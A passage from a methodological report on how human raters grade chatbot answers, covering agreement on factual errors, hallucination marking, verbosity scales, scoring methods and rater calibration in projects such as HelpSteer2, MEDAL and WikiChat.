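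| | Sentences (3 raters) | Supported or not | Detailed reason | Sentences (5 raters) | Supported or not | Detailed reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 226 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| German | 31 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 272 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Spanish | 20 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 276 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| French | 23 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 370 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Hindi | 17 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 208 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

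The paper's headline range of 0.84 to 0.93 comes from the small set, which has only thirteen sentences. Cruz Blandón and colleagues describe the larger set's results as in line with that range, but agreement was clearly lower in English, German and French. Some of the drop may have occurred because raters had no "challenging to determine" option and had to guess about hard sentences. Agreement on the larger set was still good, at 0.72 to 0.91. Between a quarter and two fifths of the sentences in the main dataset were unsupported, so this agreement isn't just an effect of faults being rare.

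Raters agreed far less about why a sentence passed or failed, which limits how useful the detailed labels are. For example, raters labelled 10% of English sentences as having wrong reasoning, but less than 2% in every other language. Cruz Blandón and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in the questions and in the models' accuracy, but with agreement this low, the English raters may just have used the label more freely.

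A language model highlighted sentences in the passages that might support the sentence under review. This saves raters time, but it could make agreement look better than it is, because it steers all raters to the same sentences, and they may all make the same mistake if the model highlights the wrong one.

### Marking the faulty passage

Raters can also leave the answer as it is and highlight the words that are wrong. In *CaLMQA* (Arora, Karpinska and colleagues, 2024), native speakers of English, German, Hindi, Fijian and Kirundi each read three chatbots' answers to 20 questions. They marked minor and major mistakes, judged factual accuracy, noted significant omissions, and then rated each answer on five levels from "unusable" to "excellent". Each language had only one rater, so the study can't show whether another speaker would have marked the same words.

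More recent projects have treated the marked passages themselves as the result. Entrants in Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition, built programs to mark hallucinated passages in answers in 14 languages. In *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a team from Central China Normal University used several language models in different roles to imitate a crowd of human markers. The team called for a marking scheme that handles disagreement better and accounts for how severe each hallucination is.

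*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor for answers about images, with 20,000 answers in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Raters sort each marked passage into one of five types: invention, mischaracterization, misread text, miscounting or other. For each character in the answer, the organizers record the share of raters who marked it, rather than settling disagreements by a vote.

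One of their English examples shows why. A chatbot describes a yellow "smiley" face on a banner in a protest photo as possibly symbolizing "positive values or demands". All three raters marked "smiley" and "positive". Two of them also marked "values or demands", and one marked "contrasting" earlier in the sentence. The raters had plainly noticed the same mistake, but they marked different words as part of it.

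The usual measure of overlap divides the number of characters that both raters marked by the number that either marked, so it depends heavily on where each mark starts and ends. Suppose an answer includes "Finland joined the European Union in 1993". One rater marks "1993", which is 4 characters, and another marks the whole clause, which is 41. They have found the same error, but their overlap is 4/41, or about 0.10. A project can reduce the problem by telling raters to mark the fewest words that would have to change to make the statement true. It can also count any two overlapping marks as agreement about the error, and measure separately how closely their edges match.

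People wrote 1,600 of the SHROOM-Visions items and deliberately put errors in them. Raters agreed more on these items than on the models' own answers. Items like these are good for reference because their writers know exactly where the errors are. But agreement on them probably overstates how much raters would agree on real answers, since the planted errors may be more obvious.

### Ticking yes-or-no faults

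With a checklist, raters only record which kinds of fault an answer contains, without splitting it into parts or marking passages. Mendonça and colleagues used a checklist of eight kinds of fault on 600 conversations, 100 in each of six languages, between chatbots and language models that played the user. Two linguistics professionals rated the conversations in each language, except German and Spanish, which had one rater each. The table gives the range of agreement across the other four languages, English, Chinese, French and Portuguese.

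| Fault | Same verdict from both raters | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Non-factual | 94–96% | 0.74–0.84 |
| Unsafe | 93–98% | 0.55–0.82 |
| Uninterpretable | 76–100% | 0.33–1.00 |
| Lacks common sense | 91–98% | 0.42–0.66 |
| Lacks empathy | 90–97% | 0.39–0.54 |
| Incoherent | 68–95% | 0.24–0.59 |
| Irrelevant | 77–92% | 0.26–0.45 |
| Repetitive | 74–97% | 0.28–0.40 |
| Overall grade, 1 to 5 | 68–84% within one grade | 0.26–0.47 |

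A yes-or-no format doesn't produce agreement by itself. Raters answered all eight items in this format, and for several of them alpha was no better than for the overall grade. The non-factual item probably did well because raters could look things up in outside references. If so, the case for judging small units is strongest for incorrect content and may not apply to other faults.

Raw agreement is again a poor guide when a fault is rare. The two French raters agreed on repetition in 97 of the 100 conversations and on false statements in 96, but alpha was 0.39 for repetition and 0.80 for false statements. These figures imply that both raters ticked repetition in one conversation, and only one rater ticked it in each of three others. For false statements, both ticked nine conversations, and only one rater ticked each of four others. Such counts are easier to understand than a coefficient,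 and any project that uses a checklist could publish them. Across the four languages, at least one rater ticked 67 conversations for false statements, and both ticked 48 of those.

That is a good result, but the sample favours errors that are fairly easy to spot. The researchers chose many of the conversations because GPT-4.1 had detected faults in them. A tick also covers a whole conversation, so two raters can agree that the conversation contains a false statement while having different statements in mind. A short note beside the tick shows which statement the rater means. In one published example, a chatbot recommends the weather app Dark Sky, and the rater notes that the app no longer operates.

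### Splitting, context and cost

The sentence "Finland joined the European Union in 1993, together with Sweden and Austria" could count as one false claim, or as three claims, about the year, Sweden and Austria, of which only the first is false. If raters split sentences into claims themselves, they may disagree about the number of errors even when they agree about the facts. Semnani and colleagues fixed the list of claims before grading started, which is the obvious remedy.

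However, when the splitter makes a mistake, every grader judges the same faulty claim, so agreement figures won't reveal the problem. In an example from the WikiChat instructions, a user asks when Chinese New Year was "this year" and the chatbot replies, "It was on February 5th." The rewritten claim has to name a year, and the example names 2022. The festival fell on February 5 in 2019 but on February 1 in 2022, so the year the splitter supplies determines whether the claim is true.

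Splitting by sentence can also cause problems, because some sentences claim almost nothing. One German answer in MEMERAG, to a question about well-known universities in Pennsylvania, contained the sentence "Here are some examples:". The published labels for that sentence are "contradiction" and "unrelated to the question". Graders need to see the question and the full reply next to each claim, as they did in the WikiChat evaluation, and they should have a way to reject a unit that makes no claim.

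Checking an answer claim by claim also misses anything the answer omitted. In the CaLMQA ratings, a statistical model based only on omissions explained 74% of the variation in overall grades, compared with 56% for one based only on factual problems. The same person noted the omissions and gave the grade, so a close match is unsurprising. Still, checking only the claims in those answers would have missed much of what the raters cared about. The remedy is to add a question or two about the whole answer, including whether its true claims together give a false impression.

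The time raters need is harder to fix. The WikiChat graders earned 20 cents per verdict and about $12 an hour, so a verdict took them about a minute, with the evidence already on the screen. The EBU's answers might contain roughly 27,000 claims. At that speed, judging each claim once would take 450 hours, and judging each three times would take 1,350. Raters who have to read more are slower. The English raters in MEMERAG needed about 25 hours for 250 short answers, or around three and a half minutes per sentence. Arora and colleagues report 20 to 40 minutes per question, for three long answers. The MEDAL checklist was much faster, taking no more than about three minutes per conversation on average.

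A project with a small budget could grade every answer as a whole, then split only the poorly graded ones into single claims, plus a random sample of the rest to catch errors the first rater missed.

### Adding up the errors

Someone still has to turn the verdicts into a score, and which chatbot wins can depend on the method. Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can take. One chatbot gives a short answer with five claims. It gets the dose right but makes two false claims about the drug's launch in Britain, giving the year as 1965 instead of 1956 and the brand as Tylenol instead of Panadol. Another chatbot gives a long answer with 20 claims. It gets the same year wrong and puts the daily limit at sixteen 500 mg tablets instead of eight.

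| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5 | 20 |
| False claims | 2 | 2 |
| Share of claims that are false | 40% | 10% |
| Weighted sum (trivial error 1, dangerous error 10) | 2 | 11 |

The two answers tie on the count, and the long one looks four times as good on the share. Only the weighted sum puts the short answer ahead, by a wide margin, because the long answer contains an error that could poison someone. But weighting requires someone to judge how serious each error is, which brings back some of the disagreement that small units were supposed to avoid. The ten-to-one ratio is also arbitrary, although here any weight above 1 for the dangerous error gives the same order.

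A chatbot can lower its share of false claims by adding true ones, without correcting anything. If the short answer also contained 15 true sentences about the chemistry of paracetamol, its share would fall from 40% to 10%. In general, adding $p$ true claims to an answer with $f$ false claims out of $n$ lowers the share from $f/n$ to $f/(n+p)$. Dividing the weighted sum by the number of claims has the same weakness. Lower scores are better, and the short answer still has the lower one, at 2/5 (0.40) compared with 11/20 (0.55) for the long answer. But ten more true claims would bring the long answer down to 11/30 (0.37), so the answer with the overdose would score better than the short one.

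A yes-or-no item such as "contains a false statement" has the opposite bias, because a chatbot could do well on it by saying very little. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with five claims has a 23% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance.

In the WikiChat study, two systems rank differently depending on whether unsupported claims are counted per reply or as a share of all claims. A version of WikiChat built on a small LLaMA model made about 3.3 claims per reply, and Wikipedia supported 91.1% of them. Atlas, a search-based system that often answered in one sentence, made about 1.4 claims per reply, with 88.8% supported. WikiChat had the smaller share of unsupported claims but made more of them, about 29 per 100 replies compared with about 16 for Atlas.

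Whether WikiChat's users were better off depends on whether they wanted the extra claims. If they did, the share of false claims is a reasonable measure, because an answer that makes more claims has more chances to go wrong. Otherwise, the extra true claims lower the share without removing any errors. It would be fairer to divide the number of false claims by the number of claims the question called for, so that padding could not improve the result. But two raters can calculate this the same way only if they agree on which claims were unnecessary.

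## Whether unnecessary content can be rated reliably

Raters agree less about unnecessary content than about errors, as in the conversations that Mendonça and colleagues collected. They can look up a fact, such as the year Finland joined the European Union, but they can't look up how much a particular reader wanted to know. In HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, the final weighted kappa was 0.79 for correctness and 0.55 for verbosity.

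Low agreement could mean that people need different things from an answer, or that the scales are unclear about what to count. Unclear scales are easier to fix.

### Four things that scales mix together

| | Example, when a user asks which year Finland joined | Does it belong on a scale for unnecessary content? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A 400-word answer | No |
| Repetition | "Finland joined in 1995. Its membership began in 1995." | Yes, from the second statement on |
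| True material off the question | "Finland has more than 180,000 lakes." | Yes |
| False or unsupported additions | "Finland has 5,000 lakes." | Yes, if the question did not call for them |

A long answer may contain unnecessary content, but how long is too long depends on the question. Four hundred words are too many for a question that asks for a year, but may be too few for one that asks how the accession talks went. A rater who finds an answer too long should be able to point to what could be cut.

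"Unsupported" means that a given source does not back a statement, which may still be true and may be what the user wanted. Raters can judge support reliably when they can see the source. The three raters in the study by Farinas and colleagues agreed closely on groundedness, and their average grades ranged from 1.62 to 1.64 out of 2. But that grade does not measure whether anyone needed the statement, so a team that wants to measure support should grade it separately.

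If a project grades unnecessary and incorrect content separately, raters should count a false aside in both grades, because the developer uses one to see how much to cut and the other to see how much is wrong. Adding the grades together penalizes the aside twice. Suppose raters deduct one point for an unnecessary aside and two for a false statement. The sentence about 5,000 lakes would then lose three points, although deleting it would remove both faults. A fairer total would deduct only the larger penalty, two points. This requires raters to note which errors occur in unnecessary material.

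If raters grade correctness by penalizing anything absent from the source, as they did for the Italian legal summaries, even a true aside would lose points twice, once as incorrect and once as unnecessary.

### NVIDIA's verbosity scale

The HelpSteer3 guidelines from Wang and colleagues keep length apart from irrelevance and repetition. In shortened form, the verbosity scale is:

| Grade | Label | When to give it |
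|---|---|---|
| 5 | Verbose | Particularly long, wordy or detailed for what the prompt requested |
| 4 | Moderately long | On the long side, but could hold more before it was fully detailed or rambling |
| 3 | Intermediate length | Neither especially long nor especially short for the prompt |
| 2 | Pretty short | On the short side, but some words or details could still go |
| 1 | Succinct | As concise as possible, with nothing beyond what the prompt requested |

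Raters judge length relative to the question. If a user asks a yes-or-no question, "yes" is succinct, while an answer that restates the question and adds an explanation is verbose. Two responses of the same length can therefore get different grades. Accuracy doesn't affect this grade, so a wrong answer can be rated succinct.

Neither end of the verbosity scale counts as good. A response can get a 5 through repetition or through what the guidelines call "rich and insightful detail", so an average verbosity of 4 is a poor measure of how much a chatbot pads its answers.

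Raters record padding under coherence and clarity instead, where a higher grade is better and they can tick "contains irrelevant information" and "contains repetitions". A small amount of either fits a grade of 4, blatant repetition or a significant amount of irrelevant content fits a 3, and a mostly irrelevant response fits a 2. Contradictions and confusing sentences lower the same grade, so a 3 without the ticks could mean that the response was padded or that it contradicted itself, and the ticks show which fault the rater found but not how much of it there was.

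The guidelines say that verbosity should normally have no direct effect on which of two responses raters choose. If the responses are otherwise tied, raters should slightly prefer the shorter one. Even so, 31.2% of the raters' written reasons contained a word about length or detail, such as "concise" or "thorough". Many raters may have meant that a response was complete, which the guidelines reward. But raters will find it hard to keep length out of their judgments when the same words describe both length and completeness.

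### Saying which end is good

On many other scales, a high grade means a fault. A tick in the MEDAL checklist always marks a problem, and the worst grade on the nuclear medicine physicians' scale was 4. Scales for unnecessary content have no standard direction. In *ConCISE*, Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025) asked raters to grade answers from 1 (very verbose) to 5 (very concise). A badly padded answer would get a 1 on this scale and a 5 on NVIDIA's verbosity scale.

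A model judge can apply such a scale in reverse. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, had language models grade the verbosity of HelpSteer2 answers from 0 to 4. The human raters had given higher grades to more verbose answers, but the models' instructions were deliberately ambiguous. They listed both thoroughness and brevity among the qualities of a helpful response, and defined 0 as the worst grade and 4 as the best.

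After grading ten answers, one model judge described a 4 as "very concise" and a 0 as useless or overly long, the reverse of the human scale. It had matched the human grade on only one of the ten. Its grades didn't consistently follow its own description either. According to its explanation, a short code snippet got a 3 for being concise, while two answers with long lists got a 4. A version of the same model without the first one's extra training gave a 4 to a very short answer on the basis that brevity was best, and a 3 to a long list in the same batch on the basis that detail was best.

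Claude Opus 4.6 then rewrote the first judge's instructions to say that a higher score meant a more verbose answer and that the judge must not invert the scale. The judge then put too much weight on length and gave 4s to answers that people had graded 2. Further rewrites told it to check whether each part added something new and useful, and to give a 2 when uncertain. On 75 new answers, the judge's mean squared error was 0.61, or a typical error of about 0.8 of a grade.

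The original instructions also described the wrong quality, so the experiment can't show how much of the confusion came from the missing direction alone. Still, stating the direction takes only one sentence, and people could plausibly make the same mistake. The judge prompt in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) includes a partial safeguard: it says that verbosity describes a response and is not something to maximize, and that the judge should compare the amount of detail with the user's request. Adding "9 = far more detail than requested" next to the grade would be safer still.

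### Whether need depends on the reader

Even with a clear scale, raters must decide what the user needed, and some researchers think disagreement is unavoidable. Mendonça and colleagues call categories such as repetition "inherently subjective", and when they interviewed several of their raters, they found that all the disagreements were matters of personal opinion. Ghafari and colleagues concede that the meaning of "non-essential" varies by field. For example, a regulatory disclosure in a financial answer may look redundant but be essential.

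The opposing view is that raters disagree because they haven't been told who is asking and why. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) proposes adding that information, as follow-up questions and answers, before anyone judges the chatbot's answers. One of its examples is the question "Is coffee good for you?" A paragraph on caffeine in pregnancy is vital for a pregnant person but probably unnecessary for a 70-year-old man. Two raters who imagine different people asking will disagree about the paragraph, even if they would agree once they knew who was asking.

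The financial example also supports this view. If what counts as necessary varies predictably between fields, a project can tell raters that the answer is for a bank's customer and must include legally required disclosures.

Some disagreement would probably remain even if raters were given a setting. The MEDAL raters had one, since they were told to judge the chatbots as partners in online small talk. We can calculate how often both raters ticked the same conversation from their percent agreement and alpha. The table covers the 400 conversations in the four languages that had two raters.

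| Fault | At least one rater ticked it | Both raters ticked it | Both, as a share of the first column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-factual | 67 | 48 | 72% |
| Irrelevant | 103 | 33 | 32% |
| Repetitive | 96 | 28 | 29% |

When one rater found a conversation repetitive, the other usually did not. Small talk is a vague purpose for a conversation, however, and the definition of "repetitive" covered unnecessary repetition "in a way that adds no value" without saying how much was too much. In one German conversation, the chatbot told an amateur astronomer several times that he had earned a shower and some sleep. The rater marked the conversation as repetitive, but someone else might have found the chatbot friendly. Two raters could agree on how often the chatbot repeated itself and on what the astronomer wanted, and still disagree about whether the repetition was excessive.

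A model judge's results also suggest that the line was unclear. GPT-4.1 judged the same conversations five times, and its verdicts had a standard deviation of about 0.07 for repetition and for irrelevance, compared with 0.036 for false statements. A model's random variation differs from disagreement between people, but it can't come from different raters having different needs. Telling raters who the reader is would help them decide what is useful, but they would also need a description of how much useless material corresponds to each grade.

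### Conciseness and relevance ratings

Ghafari and colleagues collected conciseness ratings to test an automatic measure. They took answers to questions based on 50 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o write a padded version of each, with filler and repetition but no new facts. Three people graded the answers from 1 to 5 and picked the more concise answer in pairs.

The paper doesn't report agreement between the three people, so there is no direct evidence of whether they graded alike. The automatic measure provides some indirect evidence. It uses a language model to shorten an answer in three ways and calculates how much could be cut. Three of the four models tested matched the human choice in 94% of the pairs, which would be very unlikely if people had chosen haphazardly. The correlation with the 1-to-5 grades was weaker, at 0.63 for the best model. People may find it easier to compare two answers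 than to decide whether one deserves a 3 or a 4.

But these were easy comparisons. If the pairs set an original answer against its padded version, a rater could get nearly all of them right by choosing the shorter text. The padding also contained no new facts, so the results don't show how well raters judge material that is true but irrelevant to the question, which is the hardest kind to judge. The definition behind the measure would also miss such material, because it treats an answer as concise if no word can be removed without harming the answer's meaning or accuracy. Removing the sentence about Finland's lakes would change the answer's meaning, so the sentence would count as essential. The human raters, however, saw the question and could judge whether the answer conveyed only what was necessary.

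Agreement about relevance can also look better than it is. In *ragR* (2026), which describes software for building and scoring systems that answer from retrieved documents, two people agreed almost perfectly on how relevant the answers were. An automatic scorer also agreed well with them, with an AC2 agreement coefficient between 0.854 and 0.946 in three experiments. But in the third experiment, another agreement coefficient was −0.066, because the people marked down only a few answers and the scorer marked down different ones. A fair test of agreement needs a good number of padded answers.

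### The preference for longer answers

Raters may also like unnecessary material, or at least not mind it. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions. Half the answers were about 100 words long and half about 50. Some were correct, while others contained deliberate factual errors or bad English. A group of 377 crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs, and 20 experts, all with at least a master's degree, judged a sample of 200 pairs.

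The longer answer won 57% of the crowdworkers' choices and 52% of the experts'. With only 200 expert comparisons, some of them ties, chance could easily explain the 52%. The Elo ratings are more informative. Elo is the system used for chess players, and a version with rating $R_A$ should beat one with rating $R_B$ in this share of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

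The first two columns of figures come from overall preferences. The last two come from a separate exercise in which raters judged accuracy, helpfulness and language individually.

| Version | Overall, crowdworkers | Overall, experts | Accuracy, crowdworkers | Accuracy, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1056 | 1180 |
| Long, one minor error | 1074 | 1137 | 1026 | 1090 |
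| Long, several major errors | 1025 | 892 | 1030 | 963 |
| Short, correct | 970 | 1029 | 963 | 1040 |

Crowdworkers rated a long answer with several major errors above a short answer with none. The 55-point gap between the ratings means the long answer should be preferred in about 58% of comparisons. Experts marked down the major errors but still preferred a long answer with one minor error to a short correct one. Crowdworkers rated the long correct answer and the long answer with one minor error almost the same, so they probably did little checking.

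These results don't prove that the raters overlooked unnecessary content. One question was about the best ways to deal with stress, and another 50 words could hold several more good suggestions, so preferring the longer correct answer may have been sensible. But the study does show that a project can't infer the amount of unnecessary content from which answers people prefer.

The accuracy ratings are harder to defend. Neither correct version contained factual errors, but the long one scored 93 points higher with crowdworkers and 140 points higher with experts. Length seems to have influenced raters even when they were asked about accuracy. If this bias also makes them lenient about padding, they could agree closely on how much content is unnecessary and all underestimate it. Answers with known padding would be good reference items for detecting this.

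### An illustrative four-level scale

The scale below is an untested illustration, in which a higher grade is worse. Before grading starts, the project team states who is asking and what they want the answer for. The rater then crosses out everything that could be removed without losing something this reader asked for or needs to use the answer safely.

| Grade | Label | When to give it |
|---|---|---|
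| 0 | Nothing unnecessary | The rater crosses out nothing, or only a few filler words |
| 1 | A little unnecessary | The rater crosses out more than that, up to a quarter of the answer |
| 2 | A lot unnecessary | The rater crosses out more than a quarter, up to half |
| 3 | Mostly unnecessary | The rater crosses out more than half |

Raters would also need a few rules for difficult cases:

- Keep safety warnings and corrections of mistakes in the question, even if the user did not ask for them.
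- Keep the first statement of a point and cross out repeats, unless the user wanted a summary.
- Cross out a false aside just like a true one, and record the error under incorrect content as well.
- Keep a false statement that tries to answer the question, and record it only under incorrect content.
- When in doubt, keep the material.

In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, one HelpSteer2 answer gave the chemical symbol for silicon and then added other facts about the element. The judge gave it a 3 for verbosity because of the extra facts, while the human grade was a 2. The grade for an answer like this depends on the stated reader. For example, if a user asks, "What is the chemical symbol for silicon?", the reader might be labelling a diagram or making a fact card about the element.

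| Sentence in the answer | Words | For the diagram | For the fact card |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chemical symbol for silicon is Si. | 7 | Keep | Keep |
| Silicon has atomic number 14 and is the main material in computer chips. | 13 | Cross out | Keep |
| Jöns Jacob Berzelius first isolated it in 1924. | 8 | Cross out | Keep |
| So the symbol you need is Si. | 7 | Cross out | Cross out |
| **Crossed out** | | 28 of 35 words (80%) | 7 of 35 words (20%) |
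| **Grade** | | 3 | 1 |

Berzelius isolated silicon in 1824, so the year in the third sentence is wrong and the sentence also counts as incorrect content for both readers. Deleting it is enough for the diagram, where it is an aside, but someone has to correct the year for the fact card.

Raters could still disagree. If one rater thought the person labelling the diagram might want the atomic number and kept the second sentence, the crossed-out share would fall to 43% and the grade would drop by one, to 2. The coordinator could see from the crossed-out text which sentence caused the difference.

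The cut-offs at a quarter and a half are arbitrary, and grading by the share of crossed-out words penalizes very short answers heavily. "Si. It is element 14." would get a 3 for the diagram, although the extra sentence takes a second to read. A project could report the number of crossed-out words next to the grade to distinguish answers with four unnecessary words from those with four hundred.

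## What training and calibration achieve

Raters can misread even a scale with clear level descriptions. One rater may count a missing safety warning as an error, while another ignores it because nothing in the answer is false. Calibration is meant to find such differences before they affect the results, remove those that come from misunderstanding, and keep raters consistent afterwards.

### A calibration programme in order

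Raters need a written guide first, because without one they may grade different things under the same name. *Thomson* (2026), a report on developing language models, cites Ruan and colleagues, who found at least one of eight kinds of fault in 77% of the human-evaluation guidelines they analysed. The faults include ambiguous definitions, unclear rating scales and unaddressed edge cases, though some, such as ethical oversights, have little to do with agreement between raters. *Thomson* advises teams to fix the draft guide before calibration starts, since experts' time is expensive.

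Raters need worked examples to see where one grade ends and the next begins, because "minor" and "a little" mean different things to different people. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gave raters annotated examples along with the definition of every grade. The most useful examples are borderline cases, such as an answer that only just earns a 2 and one that only just misses it.

An entry test identifies people who have not read or understood the guide. HelpSteer's raters took an English assessment and a course that ended with a test of 35 sample responses. In *MENLO* (2025), a project covering 47 languages, raters needed 80% on practice tests that the researchers had graded in advance, and those who scored lower had to retrain. The expert raters' tests used English examples, so a pass showed that they understood the categories, but not that they could apply them in another language.

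The mix of faulty and sound answers in a test matters as much as the pass mark. If nine in ten answers are free of errors, someone who marks every answer as error-free without reading it scores 90%, which would have met WikiChat's pass mark. A test should therefore include plenty of faulty answers, and the team should score raters separately on faulty and sound ones.

In a shared pilot round, all raters independently grade the same answers. This exposes questions that the guide's writers never thought of, which an entry test can't do because the writers also chose its answers. It also shows which raters are harsher than the rest. Statistical models can correct for a constant difference in severity, but it is simpler to remove it early. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot advice, instructs two raters to grade ten responses from 0 to 3, discuss every gap of two points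 or more, and look for systematic bias. The bias check is necessary because a rater who is always one point too low would never trigger a discussion.

When raters discuss a disagreement, each should explain their grade, preferably with the most senior person speaking last. If one of them overlooked a fact, the guide can stay as it is. If the guide doesn't cover the case, it needs a new rule. If they disagree about what the reader needed, the project has to specify who the reader is or accept the disagreement.

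The team should then add its decisions to the guide, or only the people at the meeting will know them. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) recommends improving the guide rather than retraining raters when agreement is too low. When the team adds a rule, it also has to regrade any earlier answers the rule affects.

Once live work begins, the team can hide reference items among the ordinary answers. These items catch raters who took care over the entry test but later stopped reading closely, and would probably have exposed rater B in the study by Ariel and colleagues. But reference grades can be wrong, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out, so the team should recheck any item where several good raters disagree with the reference grade.

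Raters can also drift, becoming harsher or more lenient over hundreds of answers. One way to check for this is to have them regrade answers from weeks earlier. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), a study of feedback on fiction, the researchers checked each rater's agreement and time per story after every batch. They graded the work of raters whose results were unusual by hand, and had other people redo about 360 responses.

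*MultiWorldBench* (2026) inspected a random 20% of every batch and gave the whole batch to someone else if more than 10% of the inspected judgments were wrong. If 20 of the 100 judgments in a batch were wrong, this check would catch the batch about four times in five. Unlike the EBU's recheck of significant issues, a random inspection can also find errors that a rater missed.

The project needs to decide in advance how to settle disputes, so that nobody can choose the method that gives the most convenient result. If three raters grade an answer 0, 0 and 3 for incorrect content, the majority grade is 0 and the average is 1, but the right grade is 3 if the third rater noticed a dangerous dose that the others missed. Someone who checks the evidence should settle disputes about facts. Disputes about unnecessary content may have no right answer, so the team can publish the individual grades.

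The team should keep the raters' original grades, because raters always agree perfectly once they have settled every dispute. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports 68% agreement before any discussion on a five-level scale, as a measure of the scale's reliability.

### What happened in HelpSteer2

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few large projects to have published rater agreement at several stages. About 1,000 raters in the United States graded English responses from 0 to 4 on five qualities. At least three raters graded each response, compared with one in the earlier HelpSteer. If their helpfulness grades differed by more than two points, two more raters graded the response. Responses had an average of 3.41 raters, so about one in five needed the extra two.

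The table shows quadratic weighted kappa at each stage.

| | Initial | After improvements | After dropping disputed samples | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 0.241 | 0.085 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.243 | 0.078 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.218 | 0.041 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.123 | 0.011 |
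| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.194 | 0.012 |

Better training probably explains some of the first gain, but discarding ratings and removing raters may also have contributed. NVIDIA and its contractor, Scale AI, clarified how to apply the guide to difficult cases, such as grading helpfulness when the user's request is unclear. In the same stage, they kept only the three closest ratings when a response had five, and removed raters whom they considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others.

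In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues credit the whole rise in kappa for helpfulness, from 0.465 to 0.706, to work on how raters interpreted the guide, and list the three-closest rule as a later step. But the paper describes the rule as part of the process that produced the 0.706. Without a kappa calculated between the two steps, readers can't tell how much each step contributed.

Keeping only the closest ratings can produce agreement even when people rate at random. If five people choose pass or fail by tossing a coin, at least three of them always match, so keeping those three gives perfect agreement. On a five-level scale, three people grading at random all agree 4% of the time, but with five people, at least three match 29% of the time. NVIDIA needed this rule for only about a fifth of the responses, but these were the most disputed ones, and quadratic kappa gives large disagreements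 extra weight.

The slides justify averaging only the three closest grades with the example of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4. The average of all five is 0.8, but the rule gives 0, which is better if the 4 was a mistake. However, if four raters gave an answer full marks for correctness without checking it, and a fifth looked up the dose and gave it a 1, the rule would discard the grade from the only rater who had checked.

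The second gain came entirely from filtering, not regrading. NVIDIA dropped about 10% of the samples because raters still differed by more than two points on helpfulness. This raised kappa by 0.078 for correctness but only 0.012 for verbosity. A likely reason is that correctness grades closely followed helpfulness grades (a correlation of 0.94), while verbosity grades hardly did (0.06). Dropping samples with large helpfulness disagreements therefore removed many disagreements about correctness but few about verbosity.

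For the same reason, the first gain in verbosity is better evidence of a real improvement than the gain in correctness. If the team chose the closest ratings mainly by helpfulness, doing so should have had little effect on verbosity, and clearer guidance or the removal of careless raters would explain most of the 0.194 gain.

The project excluded about half of all annotations. Keeping three ratings per response and then dropping a tenth of the samples would account for only about a fifth, so most of the exclusions must have come from other checks, including the removal of raters.

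Discarding some ratings may have been worthwhile for NVIDIA, which wanted clean data for training reward models. A model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on a standard test of choosing the better response, compared with 66.1% for the same base model trained on HelpSteer, although the prompts and responses had also changed. But the agreement figure of 0.793 covers only the ratings that were kept, so agreement between another project's trained raters on ordinary answers is likely to be lower.

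Filtering items can raise agreement between two annotators even when neither changes a label. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), one of three annotators labelled only 184 of 1,677 items. Restricting the comparison to those items raised agreement between the other two from 0.38 to 0.49 on a measure of label overlap (macro-F1), because the third annotator had picked items that were easier to agree on.

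Removing a rater is easier to defend when someone has checked the rater's work. *Auto-Features* (2026), a collection of labelled car adverts, removed two of 44 annotator identities after a check of all 30 of their records showed that the annotators had misread the task. Agreement between people did not change. Agreement with a language model rose slightly, from a kappa of 0.687 to 0.693, but some increase was to be expected because the 30 records were replaced with the model's own labels.

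### Removing misunderstanding or teaching conformity

People who favour strict calibration attribute most disagreement to misunderstanding. Raters who don't know whether an omission counts as an error, for example, will disagree needlessly, and one sentence in the guide can fix this. Critics reply that some disagreement is information about the answer or its readers, a position *Whose Gold?* (2026) summarizes as treating disagreement as signal, not noise. On this view, training may teach raters to repeat the organizers' opinion, and filtering removes those who still disagree. Wang and colleagues themselves accept that differences can come from individual preferences, which is one reason they tolerated gaps of up to two points.

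*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives the critics some support. In studies with fairly reliable human labels, 13 language models agreed with a human coder at an average of about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on texts that divided people. If people disagreed mostly out of carelessness, there would be little reason for models to do worse on the same texts. However, the paper attributes the disagreement to ambiguity in either the text or the instructions, and calibration can fix ambiguous instructions.

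Higher agreement between raters doesn't show that they have become more accurate. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a serious error. Rater A finds 10 of them, and rater B finds the same 10 and six more, so they agree on 94 answers. They then hold a meeting, after which they agree on all 100. If A has learned to check as carefully as B, both now find 16 errors, and A's accuracy has risen from 90% to 96%. If B has given in to A and stopped flagging doubtful cases, both now find 10, and B's accuracy has fallen from 96% to 90%.

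To tell these outcomes apart, a project needs new answers, all of its original raters, and reference items graded by someone who didn't run the training.

| What calibration did | Agreement on new answers, with every rater included | Accuracy on independent reference items |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected misunderstandings | Rises | Rises |
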